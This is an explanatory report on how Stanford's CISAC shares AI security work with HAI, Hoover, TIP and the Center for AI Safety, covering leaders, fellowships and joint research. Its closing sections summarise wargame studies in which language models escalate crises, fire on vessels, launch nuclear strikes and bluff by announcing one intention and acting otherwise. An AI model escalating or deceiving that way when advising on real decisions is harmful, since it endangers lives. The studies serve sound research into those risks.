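# How Stanford's CISAC shares AI security work with HAI, the Hoover Institution, the Cyber Policy Center and the Center for AI Safety

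## What each Stanford centre does on AI and security

Five research bodies at Stanford University study artificial intelligence (AI) and international security, each with its own leaders and subject. The Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) works on nuclear weapons, war and other threats to international security. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) funds and publishes AI research across the university. The Hoover Institution, a public policy research institution with its own fellows, runs a programme on emerging technology. The Tech Impact and Policy Center (TIP), called the Stanford Cyber Policy Center until September 2025, studies social media and AI in everyday life. At the Stanford Center for AI Safety, engineers and computer scientists look for ways to make AI systems behave reliably. The center has no connection with the San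 Francisco non-profit of almost the same name.

CISAC and TIP are part of Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI). HAI, Hoover and the Center for AI Safety are outside FSI. The political scientist Colin Kahl, who was US under secretary of defense for policy from 2021 to 2023, has directed FSI since 1 January 2026.

### CISAC and its two co-directors

CISAC dates from 1983. According to its *About* page, it grew out of the mass teach-ins on campus during the Vietnam War, and reducing nuclear risk has been a main goal from the start. Its scholars take part in Track II talks (unofficial meetings between experts from different countries) with China, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the centre added terrorism, insurgency and homeland security, and its faculty now also work on biosecurity and digital risks. The page mentions "emerging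 technologies" but not AI by name. The centre's stated work on AI is in one of its programmes, which has its own leaders.

Two people always run CISAC, one from the social sciences and one from the natural sciences. The first two were the political scientist John Lewis and the physicist Sidney Drell, according to an older CISAC page, *Center for International Security and Cooperation*. FSI says the rule exists because security problems need people from different disciplines. Arms control, for example, requires knowledge of both what an inspector can detect and why a government might cheat.

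From 2021 the co-directors were Scott Sagan, who had already held the post from 1998 to 2012, and Rodney Ewing, a geologist who studied how the materials in radioactive waste disposal behave over long periods. Ewing died in 2024. The political scientist James Fearon succeeded Sagan on 16 September 2026 (FSI, *James Fearon to Co-Lead the Center for International Security and Cooperation*, 2026), and the aerospace engineer Mykel Kochenderfer takes the natural science post on 1 January 2027 (FSI, *Mykel Kochenderfer to Join the Center for International Security and Cooperation*, 2026). That post has now gone to a physicist, a geologist and an engineer who works on decision-making algorithms. The rule requires a balance of disciplines but doesn't specify what the co-directors study, so it does not commit CISAC to work on AI.

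### HAI, Hoover and the Center for AI Safety

HAI has the widest remit of the five. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, Chris Manning and James Landay founded it in 2019 with the former provost John Etchemendy. In May 2026 the university merged it with Stanford Data Science and kept the HAI name. Landay directs the combined institute. Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026) puts HAI's network at more than 400 scholars and its lifetime grants at $60 million. The merger added a high-performance computing cluster. HAI also runs a boot camp on AI for policymakers in Congress and produces the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field.

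Stanford HAI's *About* page divides the institute's work into three "pillars": using AI to speed up discovery, changing education, and understanding and shaping AI for the good of society. Security has no pillar of its own, so research on AI and war would fall under the third, along with research on jobs, medicine and public trust.

Hoover's relevant unit is the Technology Policy Accelerator, led by the political scientist Amy Zegart. According to the Hoover Institution's *Technology Policy Accelerator* page, it aims to help government and business leaders understand emerging technology and its geopolitical implications so that they can "advance American interests and values". CISAC covers similar subjects, but its stated purpose is to build a safer world. The accelerator's initiatives cover defence technology, biotechnology strategy and space policy, and include its own Track II dialogue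 and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a report for policymakers.

The Center for AI Safety is much more technical. Its three co-directors are Clark Barrett, a computer scientist, and Grace Gao and Kochenderfer, both from aeronautics and astronautics. The centre aims to develop rigorous techniques for building trustworthy AI systems and establishing confidence in how they behave. Its *Our People* page lists a research topic for each graduate student. Several students work on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system cannot do certain things. Others work on robots that plan safe paths, and four work on navigation on or around the Moon. No student's listed topic is deterrence, arms control or relations between states.

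Stanford HAI's *Research Centers & Partners* page lists the Center for AI Safety among HAI's own centres and labs, and puts CISAC, Hoover and the Cyber Policy Center in a separate group of Stanford partners. The page is useful evidence of how the centres are affiliated, but it uses a name that the Cyber Policy Center dropped in September 2025.

### From the Cyber Policy Center to TIP

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center opened at FSI in June 2019. An early announcement, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Kelly Born to Join Cyber Policy Center as Executive Director*, has it starting with four programmes:

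- the Program on Democracy and the Internet;
- the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance (GTG);
- the Internet Observatory;
- the Global Digital Policy Incubator.

The Cyber Policy Center's initial list of subjects included AI, cybersecurity, misinformation and human rights. But its first white paper was about elections, and made 45 recommendations for protecting the 2020 US presidential vote from interference.

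GTG was the programme closest to CISAC's field. Its founders expected AI, quantum computing and connected devices to "revolutionize warfare", in the words of the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance* page. They wanted to study how governments and businesses would manage the risks. They also planned for GTG to run the cyber policy specialisation in FSI's master's degree and short courses for congressional staff and journalists.

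After the COVID-19 pandemic began, the centre became a joint initiative of FSI and Stanford Law School, led by the law professor Nathaniel Persily and Dan Boneh of the School of Engineering. By then it had six programmes, according to Stanford Law School: the four founding programmes, including GTG, and two newer ones, the Program on Platform Regulation and the Social Media Lab. Jeff Hancock, the communication scholar who founded the Social Media Lab, later joined Persily as co-director, according to FSI's *Jeff Hancock Named Co-Director of the Cyber Policy Center*.

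The Cyber Policy Center ended under that name in September 2025. A notice on the old site, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *About* page, directs readers to TIP, where the work continues "with a broader scope". Hancock is TIP's founding director. Tech Impact and Policy Center's *About The Center* page lists four programmes:

- AI and Digital Literacy;
- Youth and Phones;
- AI and the Future of Social Science;
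- Re-imagining Social Media.

None of the four is about international security. TIP also takes on affiliated research projects, runs a yearly conference on trust and safety (the work of keeping abuse off online platforms) and publishes a journal on the same subject. Its scope may well be broader than the Cyber Policy Center's on families, schools and social media, but it is narrower on warfare and statecraft.

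### Where GTG went

GTG is now at CISAC, which hosts the programme's home page on its site and names Kahl and Andrew Grotto as the programme's two leaders. Grotto, a former senior director for cybersecurity policy at the White House under Presidents Obama and Trump, had earlier led GTG alone, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *GTG People* page. Kahl kept his post in the programme when he became director of FSI, according to FSI's *Colin H. Kahl* profile.

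When the move happened is harder to establish. Neither CISAC nor FSI gives a date or a reason in its descriptions of the programme, and the dated traces overlap:

- In July 2025, two months before the Cyber Policy Center closed, AfghanEvac's *Leadership Team* page already had Kahl as faculty director of "CISAC's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance". AfghanEvac is an outside group that Kahl advises.
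- In November 2025 FSI used the same wording in its own announcement, FSI's *Colin Kahl Named Director of the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies*. The date, 13 November, comes from Stanford Report's *Colin Kahl named director of the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies* (2025).
- In December 2025 somebody refreshed GTG's description at the old Cyber Policy Center address, where it appears as Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *About Us* (2025). The same text is on CISAC's site.
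- In August 2026 the Stanford Cyber Policy Center address still carried a copy of GTG's research agenda.

The leftover pages at the old address prove little, since websites often stay online after the offices that made them close. The July 2025 biography is more informative because it suggests that people close to the programme thought of it as CISAC's before TIP existed, though it may only reflect Kahl's own fellowship at CISAC. The dates of the two centres are therefore not enough to conclude that the change to TIP forced GTG out.

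### What GTG does on AI

CISAC's published research agenda for GTG includes AI governance, semiconductor supply chains in East Asia and Track II exchanges on cybersecurity. Three GTG projects relate most directly to AI.

Researchers on CISAC's AI for Peace project study how the United States and its allies can use their lead in AI to spread its benefits fairly and encourage trustworthy use. They look at the infrastructure that countries at different levels of wealth would need to run AI at scale, what governments in the Global South want from the technology, and how states might cooperate on harms that cross borders. CISAC gives no dates for the project. In 2026, FSI published a memo that addresses the same questions through "AI sovereignty", roughly a country's wish to control the AI it depends on. The memo draws on research by GTG and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think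 tank in Washington. It argues that American leadership gives the United States a limited and probably shrinking opportunity to shape how AI spreads, and that a workable strategy has to begin with what other countries want.

The Future of Decision-Making Project is the most visibly active of the three. Its researchers study how relying on AI for advice in war or in a crisis affects the judgement of officers and officials. They name the main dangers as over-reliance, the erosion of judgement and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny). Bradley Boyd, a senior military fellow at CISAC, founded the project. The government of Estonia pays for most of it, and the University of Exeter also supports it, according to CISAC's *The Future of Decision–Making* page. The foreign government funding is relevant because the project hopes to influence how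 allied militaries govern AI, but it is not evidence that the findings are biased.

The project held a workshop on 3 June 2026. According to the programme in CISAC's *The Future of Decision-Making* (2026), the workshop paired Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, with Jack Shanahan, a retired general and founding director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Short papers for a second workshop were due in August 2026, and full papers for an edited book are due on 18 December.

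DigiChina is older than GTG. Its staff translate and explain Chinese documents on technology policy, including rules on data, cybersecurity and AI, so that people who don't read Chinese can follow what the Chinese government is doing. The project began publishing in 2017, and its editor, Graham Webster, brought it to Stanford from the think tank New America in 2019, according to CISAC's *Graham Webster* profile. Webster was still leading it within GTG in July 2026, when the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) introduced him as the moderator of an event.

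### CISAC's other programmes

When FSI announced Fearon's appointment in September 2026, it named three more lines of CISAC work that touch on AI or could: biosecurity, existential risks and cyber policy. FSI said all three "continue to have relevance and reach", which does not establish how active they are.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) has the clearest record of recent activity. Faculty and students launched it on 15 May 2020 to work on global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could kill much or all of humanity. Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine, and Paul Edwards, a senior research scholar at CISAC, direct it and teach a class on preventing human extinction. By June 2022 it had received more than $1.5 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* entry. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises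 donors, describes CISAC as SERI's umbrella organisation on its *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* page. Luby and Edwards are also affiliated faculty of the Center for AI Safety.

SERI held a day-long symposium on emerging technologies on 3 April 2026. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026) lists talks by Kahl on AI and geopolitics, the philosopher Rob Reich of HAI on AI's large-scale effects on society, Rose Gottemoeller of CISAC on weapons of mass destruction and Ken Bernard of Hoover on biodefence. It gives one speaker's affiliation as TIP's predecessor, the "Cyber Policy Center", a name that had lapsed seven months earlier.

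Less is documented about biosecurity. CISAC's undated *Developing biosecurity strategies in a changing world* lists the programme's aims as understanding the risks of life sciences research and testing ways to govern it. It does not mention AI, although AI tools that help design biological agents would easily fit the programme's remit.

Cyber policy is in a similar state. In *An Evolving Research Agenda in Cyber Policy and Security*, Herb Lin sorted dozens of problems by the expertise they require, and AI is not among them. The text is undated, but its photographs are from 2014. Lin does ask how national leaders can keep command of their cyber forces in a fast-moving conflict when some of those forces are software agents acting on their own, a question that is still relevant. FSI still links to this agenda as current work, so either CISAC's cyber research has moved on without a new public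 statement or GTG has taken over much of it, but the public descriptions don't show which.

### Where the remits overlap

On paper, the centres divide the subjects fairly well. CISAC covers war and statecraft, TIP covers online life, and the Center for AI Safety covers the engineering of reliable systems. HAI and Hoover fit this division less neatly. HAI has a topic page for *International Affairs, International Security, International Development*, and Stanford HAI's *New Stanford Grants Tackle AI's Impact on Global Security and Geopolitics* (2026) describes how it joined Hoover's accelerator in August 2026 in funding research on AI and global security. Descriptions of the centres' roles also overlap. In CISAC's *About Us* text, GTG's leaders call their programme Stanford's "focal point" for research on technology and global affairs, while the university's president, Jonathan Levin, calls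 HAI "the front door for AI at Stanford".

A centre's mandate is good evidence of what its leaders want to be responsible for, but not of who does the research. Every description of the Future of Decision-Making Project places it at CISAC, yet its team includes Nand Mulchandani, a visiting fellow at Hoover, whom the organisers chose to moderate the main panel in June.

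## People who hold posts in more than one centre

Staff lists reflect the actual research more closely than mandates do. Six people matter most to CISAC's ties with the other centres on AI: the new co-directors, Mykel Kochenderfer and James Fearon; Amy Zegart, who leads Hoover's Technology Policy Accelerator; Andrew Grotto of GTG; Herbert Lin, who studies cyber policy; and Max Lamparth, a physicist by training who works on the safety of large language models (AI systems that write text in reply to instructions). All but Fearon hold posts at more than one centre. The table gives their posts as listed in 2026.

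| Person | CISAC or FSI | HAI | Hoover | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer | CISAC co-director from 1 January 2027 | Senior fellow | – | Co-director |
| Fearon | CISAC co-director; FSI senior fellow | – | – | – |
| Zegart | FSI senior fellow | Associate director and senior fellow | Senior fellow (joint) | – |
| Grotto | CISAC research scholar; GTG director | – | Visiting fellow (as of January) | – |
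| Lin | CISAC senior research scholar | On the faculty list, with no HAI title | Research fellow | – |
| Lamparth | FSI affiliate; former CISAC fellow | – | Research fellow | Affiliated researcher |

TIP has no column because none of the six has a listed post there.

Some titles in the table are not paid jobs. At American universities, a joint appointment normally splits one person's post between two units. A courtesy appointment gives somebody employed elsewhere a title and some privileges, usually without pay, and an affiliate may have no duties. The Hoover Institution marks some fellows as "joint" or "courtesy" but doesn't define the words. Zegart is a joint senior fellow at Hoover and a professor of political science by courtesy. The bioengineer Drew Endy is a senior fellow by courtesy at both Hoover and FSI. The centres' profiles don't give the source of anyone's salary, so these labels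 are the best guide to which posts are paid, but most posts have no label.

### Kochenderfer and Fearon

FSI announced Kochenderfer's CISAC post on 11 November 2026. It described him as an associate professor, the director of the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory and a senior fellow at HAI, but did not mention the Stanford Center for AI Safety. He has co-directed that centre since 2018, according to Coursalytics' *Mykel Kochenderfer*, a copy of his Stanford profile on a course-listing site. The centre still had him as co-director in October 2026, before the announcement, but FSI did not say whether he would stay on. If he does, he will help run both CISAC and the Center for AI Safety from January.

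Kochenderfer's background is in aviation. His research on airspace and collision avoidance led to ACAS X, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and recommends manoeuvres to pilots. At HAI he is trying to apply the principles that made flying safe to the safety and governance of AI. His link to CISAC began when he took Scott Sagan's class on international security as a Stanford undergraduate.

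In an interview published with the announcement, Kochenderfer said he was particularly interested in building international consensus on the responsible development and use of AI. He pointed to aviation and nuclear technology, where countries share standards and exchange safety information. He said he wanted to find out which lessons from those fields apply to AI and "what needs to be done differently". He also worries that people will rely on AI before anyone has validated it properly, and wants governments to know how to coordinate during an AI-related security incident.

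The comparison with aviation is promising but has an obvious weakness. Airlines in rival countries can tell each other about a faulty part because hardly anyone gains from a crash, but a government that discovers a dangerous flaw in an AI system might prefer to keep it secret and use it. Nuclear technology may be a better guide, since states have shared some safety information about reactors while remaining military rivals. Kochenderfer described these aims before taking up the post, and CISAC has not yet announced a research programme to go with them.

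Fearon is connected to AI through his research. FSI lists him at two of its centres, CISAC and the Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, and mentions no post at HAI, Hoover or the Center for AI Safety. He is known for studies of why wars start and how states bargain in a crisis. In 2021 and 2022 he was a senior adviser at the Pentagon, working mainly on the 2022 National Defense Strategy.

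Fearon's current research covers AI and the stability of nuclear deterrence, the risk that US and Chinese defence postures lead to escalation in the western Pacific, and the design of defence bureaucracies. Deterrence is stable when each side expects it could strike back after an attack, so that neither gains by going first. AI could weaken that expectation by helping one side find the other's submarines or mobile missiles, or strengthen it, for example by making warning of an attack more reliable. FSI does not say which effect he is studying.

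### Zegart, Grotto and Lin

Zegart has senior posts at three of the bodies. She was co-director of CISAC from 2013 to 2018 and in the same years founded and co-directed the Stanford Cyber Policy Program, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Amy Zegart* profile. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Amy Zegart* profile still gives CISAC's address in Encina Hall as her office but lists no CISAC title for her.

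Her role at HAI has grown. Coursalytics' *Amy Beth Zegart*, another copied profile, lists her as only a faculty affiliate of HAI, but says she has chaired its steering committee on AI and international security since 2021. By November 2023 she was "the new HAI associate director", according to Stanford HAI's *Amy Zegart* (2023), an article on how intelligence agencies could use AI. She still had that post in October 2026, when Morgan (2026), in *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power*, introduced her as a guest on Kahl's podcast. Zegart is therefore well placed to bring the centres together, but a podcast appearance is not joint research, and her titles don't show how often she works with CISAC's scholars.

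Grotto came to Stanford on a two-year appointment as the William J. Perry International Security Fellow at CISAC and a research fellow at Hoover, according to *Andrew Grotto named CISAC fellow* from the Freeman Spogli Institute (FSI). He has stayed much longer, and the two institutions now list his titles differently. In January 2026 the Hoover Institution listed him as a visiting fellow who also held the Perry fellowship. In May 2026 FSI's *Andrew Grotto* profile listed him as a CISAC research scholar and director of GTG, and did not mention Hoover. The Hoover post may have ended in between, but it seems more likely that FSI left it out, because a visiting fellowship is a minor title compared with running a programme.

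Herbert Lin holds posts at both CISAC and the Hoover Institution. When Hoover listed the speakers for the Washington launch of the 2026 Stanford Emerging Technology Review, it gave his Hoover fellowship and his role as the review's editor-in-chief but not his CISAC post, probably because those titles suited a Hoover event. In November 2026, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Herbert Lin* profile still had him as a senior research scholar at CISAC, with an office in Encina Hall, and Hoover's own staff biography gives the same post. The institute's profile is the more current of the two, since it records that his time on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* ended in 2025, while Hoover's biography still has him as a member.

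HAI also lists Lin among its faculty, but its *Herbert Lin* profile identifies him by his CISAC and Hoover posts. A name on two lists does not prove shared work, because a scholar can join a second centre for its seminars, computing or reputation and do all of the research at the first. Better evidence would be a study with authors from both centres, a grant that both hold or a junior researcher whom both supervise.

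### The HAI-CISAC fellowships

Junior fellowships are easier to interpret than senior titles, because a fellow usually spends a fixed period on a stated project. HAI and CISAC shared such fellowships from HAI's first full academic year, 2019–20, when HAI named two "HAI-CISAC" fellows. Shazeda Ahmed (spelled "Shazeeda" by HAI) was a predoctoral fellow, meaning a doctoral student finishing a dissertation, and Shunryu Colin Garvey was a postdoctoral fellow. Ahmed had done fieldwork in Beijing on how technology firms work with the Chinese government on its social credit system, according to SSRC's *Shazeda Ahmed* profile.

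HAI ran similar fellowships with Stanford's ethics centre, its business school and its journalism programme. The accounts published with the list show $942,590 spent on postdocs and fellows, about a tenth of HAI's expenditure, but don't separate CISAC's share. The same list includes Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who was HAI's international policy fellow and the Cyber Policy Center's international policy director at the same time.

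There is some evidence of who paid for a later fellowship, held by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. ChinaFile describes him as a former postdoctoral fellow at CISAC "sponsored by" HAI. But Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) calls him a "Stanford HAI Postdoctoral Fellow" in its account of a discussion on computing resources and US national security, so adding up the two centres' fellows would count him twice.

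Two more fellows arrived in 2022 in HAI-CISAC posts, which Stanford HAI (2022) described as joint appointments. Julie George, a doctoral student at Cornell, studied the conditions under which AI, robotics and cyber technologies spread between countries. CISAC also listed her among its new fellows. Ian Reynolds, from American University, was writing a history of AI in US military command and control.

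After that the arrangement faded. CISAC advertised a "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Policy Fellowship" for 2023–24, along with fellowships tied to the Cyber Policy Center, the Internet Observatory and SERI. But Stanford HAI's (2023) list of graduate and postdoctoral fellows for that year has no HAI-CISAC fellow. HAI's graduate fellows that year appear to have been Stanford students, whereas George and Reynolds came from other universities. HAI may have changed its fellowships to support people already on campus.

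CISAC's call for 2025–26 no longer included the AI policy fellowship. The only category it still shared with the Cyber Policy Center was the Social Media Lab fellowship, for research on young people's well-being or on AI in everyday communication. Fellows in that category would work at the Cyber Policy Center, according to Fundit's *CISAC Fellowships for International Security Studies*, a copy of the call on a French funding site. CISAC's main call for 2026–27 dropped that category too. Neither centre has explained the changes, so there's no good reason to read them as a falling-out. HAI still funds security research in other ways, including a $100,000 grant it announced in 2026 for work on monitoring nuclear proliferation.

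### Max Lamparth

Lamparth's fellowship connected CISAC with the Center for AI Safety. After completing a doctorate in Munich in August 2023, he became a postdoctoral fellow of both centres and of SERI. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Max Lamparth* profile lists his advisers as Clark Barrett of the Center for AI Safety and SERI's two directors, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards. This joint supervision by engineers and security scholars is stronger evidence of a connection than a shared title. Lamparth also created a Stanford course, Introduction to AI Safety.

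He researched how to make language models easier to interpret and harder to misuse. CISAC interviewed him for its *Fellowship Spotlight* about the models' use in mental healthcare and in wargames, a use he studied with other Stanford scholars.

Lamparth moved to a research fellowship at Hoover and the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory on 1 September 2025 (Lamparth, 2025). The Center for AI Safety still listed him as a postdoctoral scholar in October 2026, while Hoover describes him as affiliated with the centre and FSI lists him as an affiliate. His new post keeps an indirect link to CISAC because Kochenderfer directs the laboratory.

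### Fellowships on AI now

In spring 2026 CISAC advertised two one-year postdoctoral fellowships on AI, with a deadline of 8 June. People from both CISAC and Hoover were to supervise one of them, which makes it the closest thing to a joint post. None of the fellowships in CISAC's current calls lists HAI or the Center for AI Safety as a partner.

That fellowship is on AI in strategic stability and military competition. Kahl is the main supervisor. The fellow would also work with Lin, with Rose Gottemoeller, who has posts at both CISAC and Hoover, and with Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming initiative and is a CISAC affiliate. The research has several connected parts:

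- The team is studying how AI could function in nuclear command and control (the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders) and elsewhere in nuclear forces. It will build a dataset from this research to generate scenarios for wargames.
- AI specialists and nuclear policy experts will give their views on when AI might make deterrence more or less effective.
- Those views will shape tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a crisis, and later wargames.

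Schneider's part in this project shows why ties shouldn't be ranked by title. Schneider is an "affiliate", which is about the weakest title a centre can give, yet would be helping to guide a CISAC fellow's daily research.

The second fellowship, supervised by Kahl and Grotto, is on the geopolitics of AI. Its premise is that the United States and its allies want to sell AI abroad before China does, but moving quickly leaves less time to deal with risks such as cyberattacks or loss of control over powerful systems. The fellow would look for policies that reconcile speed with safety, and study how middle powers and emerging economies adopt AI.

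CISAC has not identified who, if anyone, received either post. Its list of fellows for 2026–27 includes a US Air Force officer studying the ethics of military AI and an Army reservist studying how AI affects propaganda and public trust. Both are visiting scholars, and neither is listed with a second Stanford centre. In 2025–26, CISAC had a postdoctoral fellow, Anna-Katharina Ferl, who worked on military AI and the human role in future warfare and had no joint title.

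## Joint studies and shared research grants

The clearest case of joint AI research at these centres is a wargame about a crisis near Taiwan. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared the choices of national security experts with those of large language models playing the same game. The six authors came from three Stanford bodies:

- Max Lamparth from both CISAC and the Center for AI Safety;
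- Anthony Corso from the Center for AI Safety;
- Oriana Skylar Mastro and Harold Trinkunas from CISAC;
- Jacob Ganz and Jacquelyn Schneider from the Hoover Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative.

None of them listed HAI as an affiliation.

The three bodies also helped pay for the authors' time. CISAC, the Center for AI Safety and SERI each partly funded Lamparth, CISAC and Open Philanthropy funded Trinkunas, and Hoover funded Schneider. This funding is better evidence of cooperation than the affiliations alone, although the authors mention no single grant for the whole project. Lamparth was the only author with posts in both engineering and security, so the link between CISAC and the Center for AI Safety may have depended on one fellow.

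### How the Taiwan game worked

The game is set in 2026, then two years in the future. A US carrier strike group faces many small boats from China's maritime militia near the Taiwan Strait. The researchers recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, government, intelligence or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team played the National Security Council and advised the president. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid an escalating crisis with China.

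Every team made two moves. In the first, it recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly described the weapon's accuracy as high or low, and separately did the same for the crew's level of training. Before the second move, every team learned that the president had used the weapon, whatever the team had advised, and that a misfire had caused casualties among the militia. Each team then planned a response to China. For some teams, chosen at random, China wanted to escalate, and for the rest it wanted to keep the status quo.

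These three variations gave eight versions of the game. Across both moves, teams had 21 possible actions, including diplomacy, sanctions, cyberattacks and military strikes, and the designers tried to ensure none was clearly the best. A team's choices in the first move didn't affect the situation in the second. This made the teams easier to compare, but it also meant that no team faced the consequences of its own escalation.

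The researchers gave the same briefing to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and told each one to simulate a team of six players, including their discussion. People and models never played against each other. The researchers ran ten simulated teams through each of the eight versions, for 80 games per configuration (a model with a particular set of instructions).

### What the models did differently

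GPT-3.5 matched the human teams' frequency on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which is a loose test with only 48 human teams. Counting matches also treats gathering intelligence and opening fire as equally important. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more likely than the two newer models to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically.

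The researchers measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. Simulating a discussion first made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more aggressive, which brought them closer to the human level. Longer discussions tended to push GPT-4o above that level. The models were therefore not consistently more or less aggressive than the experts. In the first move, all three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting.

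GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers included the president's priorities in the briefing than when they left them out, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. Protecting American lives ranked higher on the list, which may explain the result.

The simulated discussions were poor. Players made short statements, hardly responded to each other and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony". GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, but telling the models that players had to argue their way to an agreement did not solve the problem.

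Changing the players' ages, genders and professional backgrounds also made no significant difference to any model's choices. Describing everyone on a team as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference either. This is a serious weakness in a substitute for human players, since one reason to run a wargame is to learn how different people handle the same crisis.

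The models were also more likely than people to become aggressive in the second move after de-escalating in the first. Human teams did so 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The human figure is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so the gap with GPT-4 may not be real.

The model results are dated, since the three models are several generations old. The researchers expected more capable models to produce better discussions, but were less hopeful that further training would make the models' strategic preferences predictable. The human results should stay useful for longer. The team released its code and data, apart from private information about the players, so other researchers could test a current model in the same game and compare it with the same 48 teams.

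### The earlier study and HAI's policy brief

Lamparth and Schneider had already worked together on a game without human players. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the game, in which AI models controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Four of the six authors were affiliated with Stanford, and the other two were at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Northeastern University.

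In each game, one model played all eight countries. Every day, each country could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. A separate model then described the consequences. Some games began peacefully, others after an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers scored each country's actions on a scale that rose steeply with severity, so that a few violent acts outweighed many minor ones.

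All five models in the study escalated, sometimes very suddenly, and none showed a significant tendency to de-escalate. Nuclear strikes were rare except by GPT-4-Base, which launched them a third as often as it sent messages. OpenAI had not trained that model on human feedback, which teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm. OpenAI never released it publicly, so its behaviour is better evidence of the value of that training than of how any product a defence ministry might buy would behave.

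In May 2024, HAI published a policy brief on the work, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which advised governments to hold off on using language models for real military and diplomatic decisions. The brief's author biographies place Lamparth at CISAC and the Center for AI Safety, Schneider at Hoover, and Anka Reuel at Kochenderfer's Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory. The biographies list no HAI post for anyone, although Reuel has a profile on HAI's site. CISAC lists the original paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, on its site.

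HAI publishes research by CISAC and Hoover scholars, including some it doesn't employ. The brief gives no sign that HAI commissioned or paid for the study.

The brief's advice has also met opposition. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran a simpler version of the game at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Separately, telling the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. They concluded that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature.

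Their experiment is good evidence that the original results depended on settings that any user can change. It is weaker evidence that the models are safe to use, because Elbaum and Panter tested one small model from a peaceful starting point, and the countries still escalated somewhat. If fewer than 50 extra words can reduce escalation, a few careless words might also increase it.

### Newer wargames outside Stanford

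Researchers elsewhere have since tested much newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. He ran 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders moved at once, and each announced an intention and then chose an action that could differ from it, so a model could bluff. Payne also added occasional accidents that made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

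No model ever gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing badly. Models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won three-quarters of its games with one.

Payne criticises earlier studies, including the two from Stanford, for typically using one-off decisions or games too simple to show how reputations and learning affect a crisis. This criticism applies to the Taiwan game, whose two moves were independent, but less so to the 14-day game. Payne also says the models in the Taiwan game were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but the game's mixed results don't support so strong a claim.

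The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI produced *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which uses 151 scenarios about nuclear escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how the question described the danger. They ran every version five times on each of eight models, collecting about 380,000 answers.

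In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats, not use. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, so a single answer is a poor guide to what a model tends to recommend.

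The four studies differ too much for anyone to rank their results:

| Study | What the models did | Nuclear options | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | Simulated a US team over two moves | No | 214 experts |
| Rivera and colleagues | Ran eight countries for 14 days | Yes | None |
| Payne | Led two rival nuclear powers | Yes | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answered separate multiple-choice questions | Yes, in the escalation scenarios | None |

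The length of a game alone can greatly change the figures. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of Payne's games. Those games averaged about 16 turns, whereas the benchmark's 8% to 23% is for single answers and includes threats as well. If each of two players had a 5% chance of using such a weapon on any turn, independently of earlier turns, at least one of them would use it in about 80% of 16-turn games.

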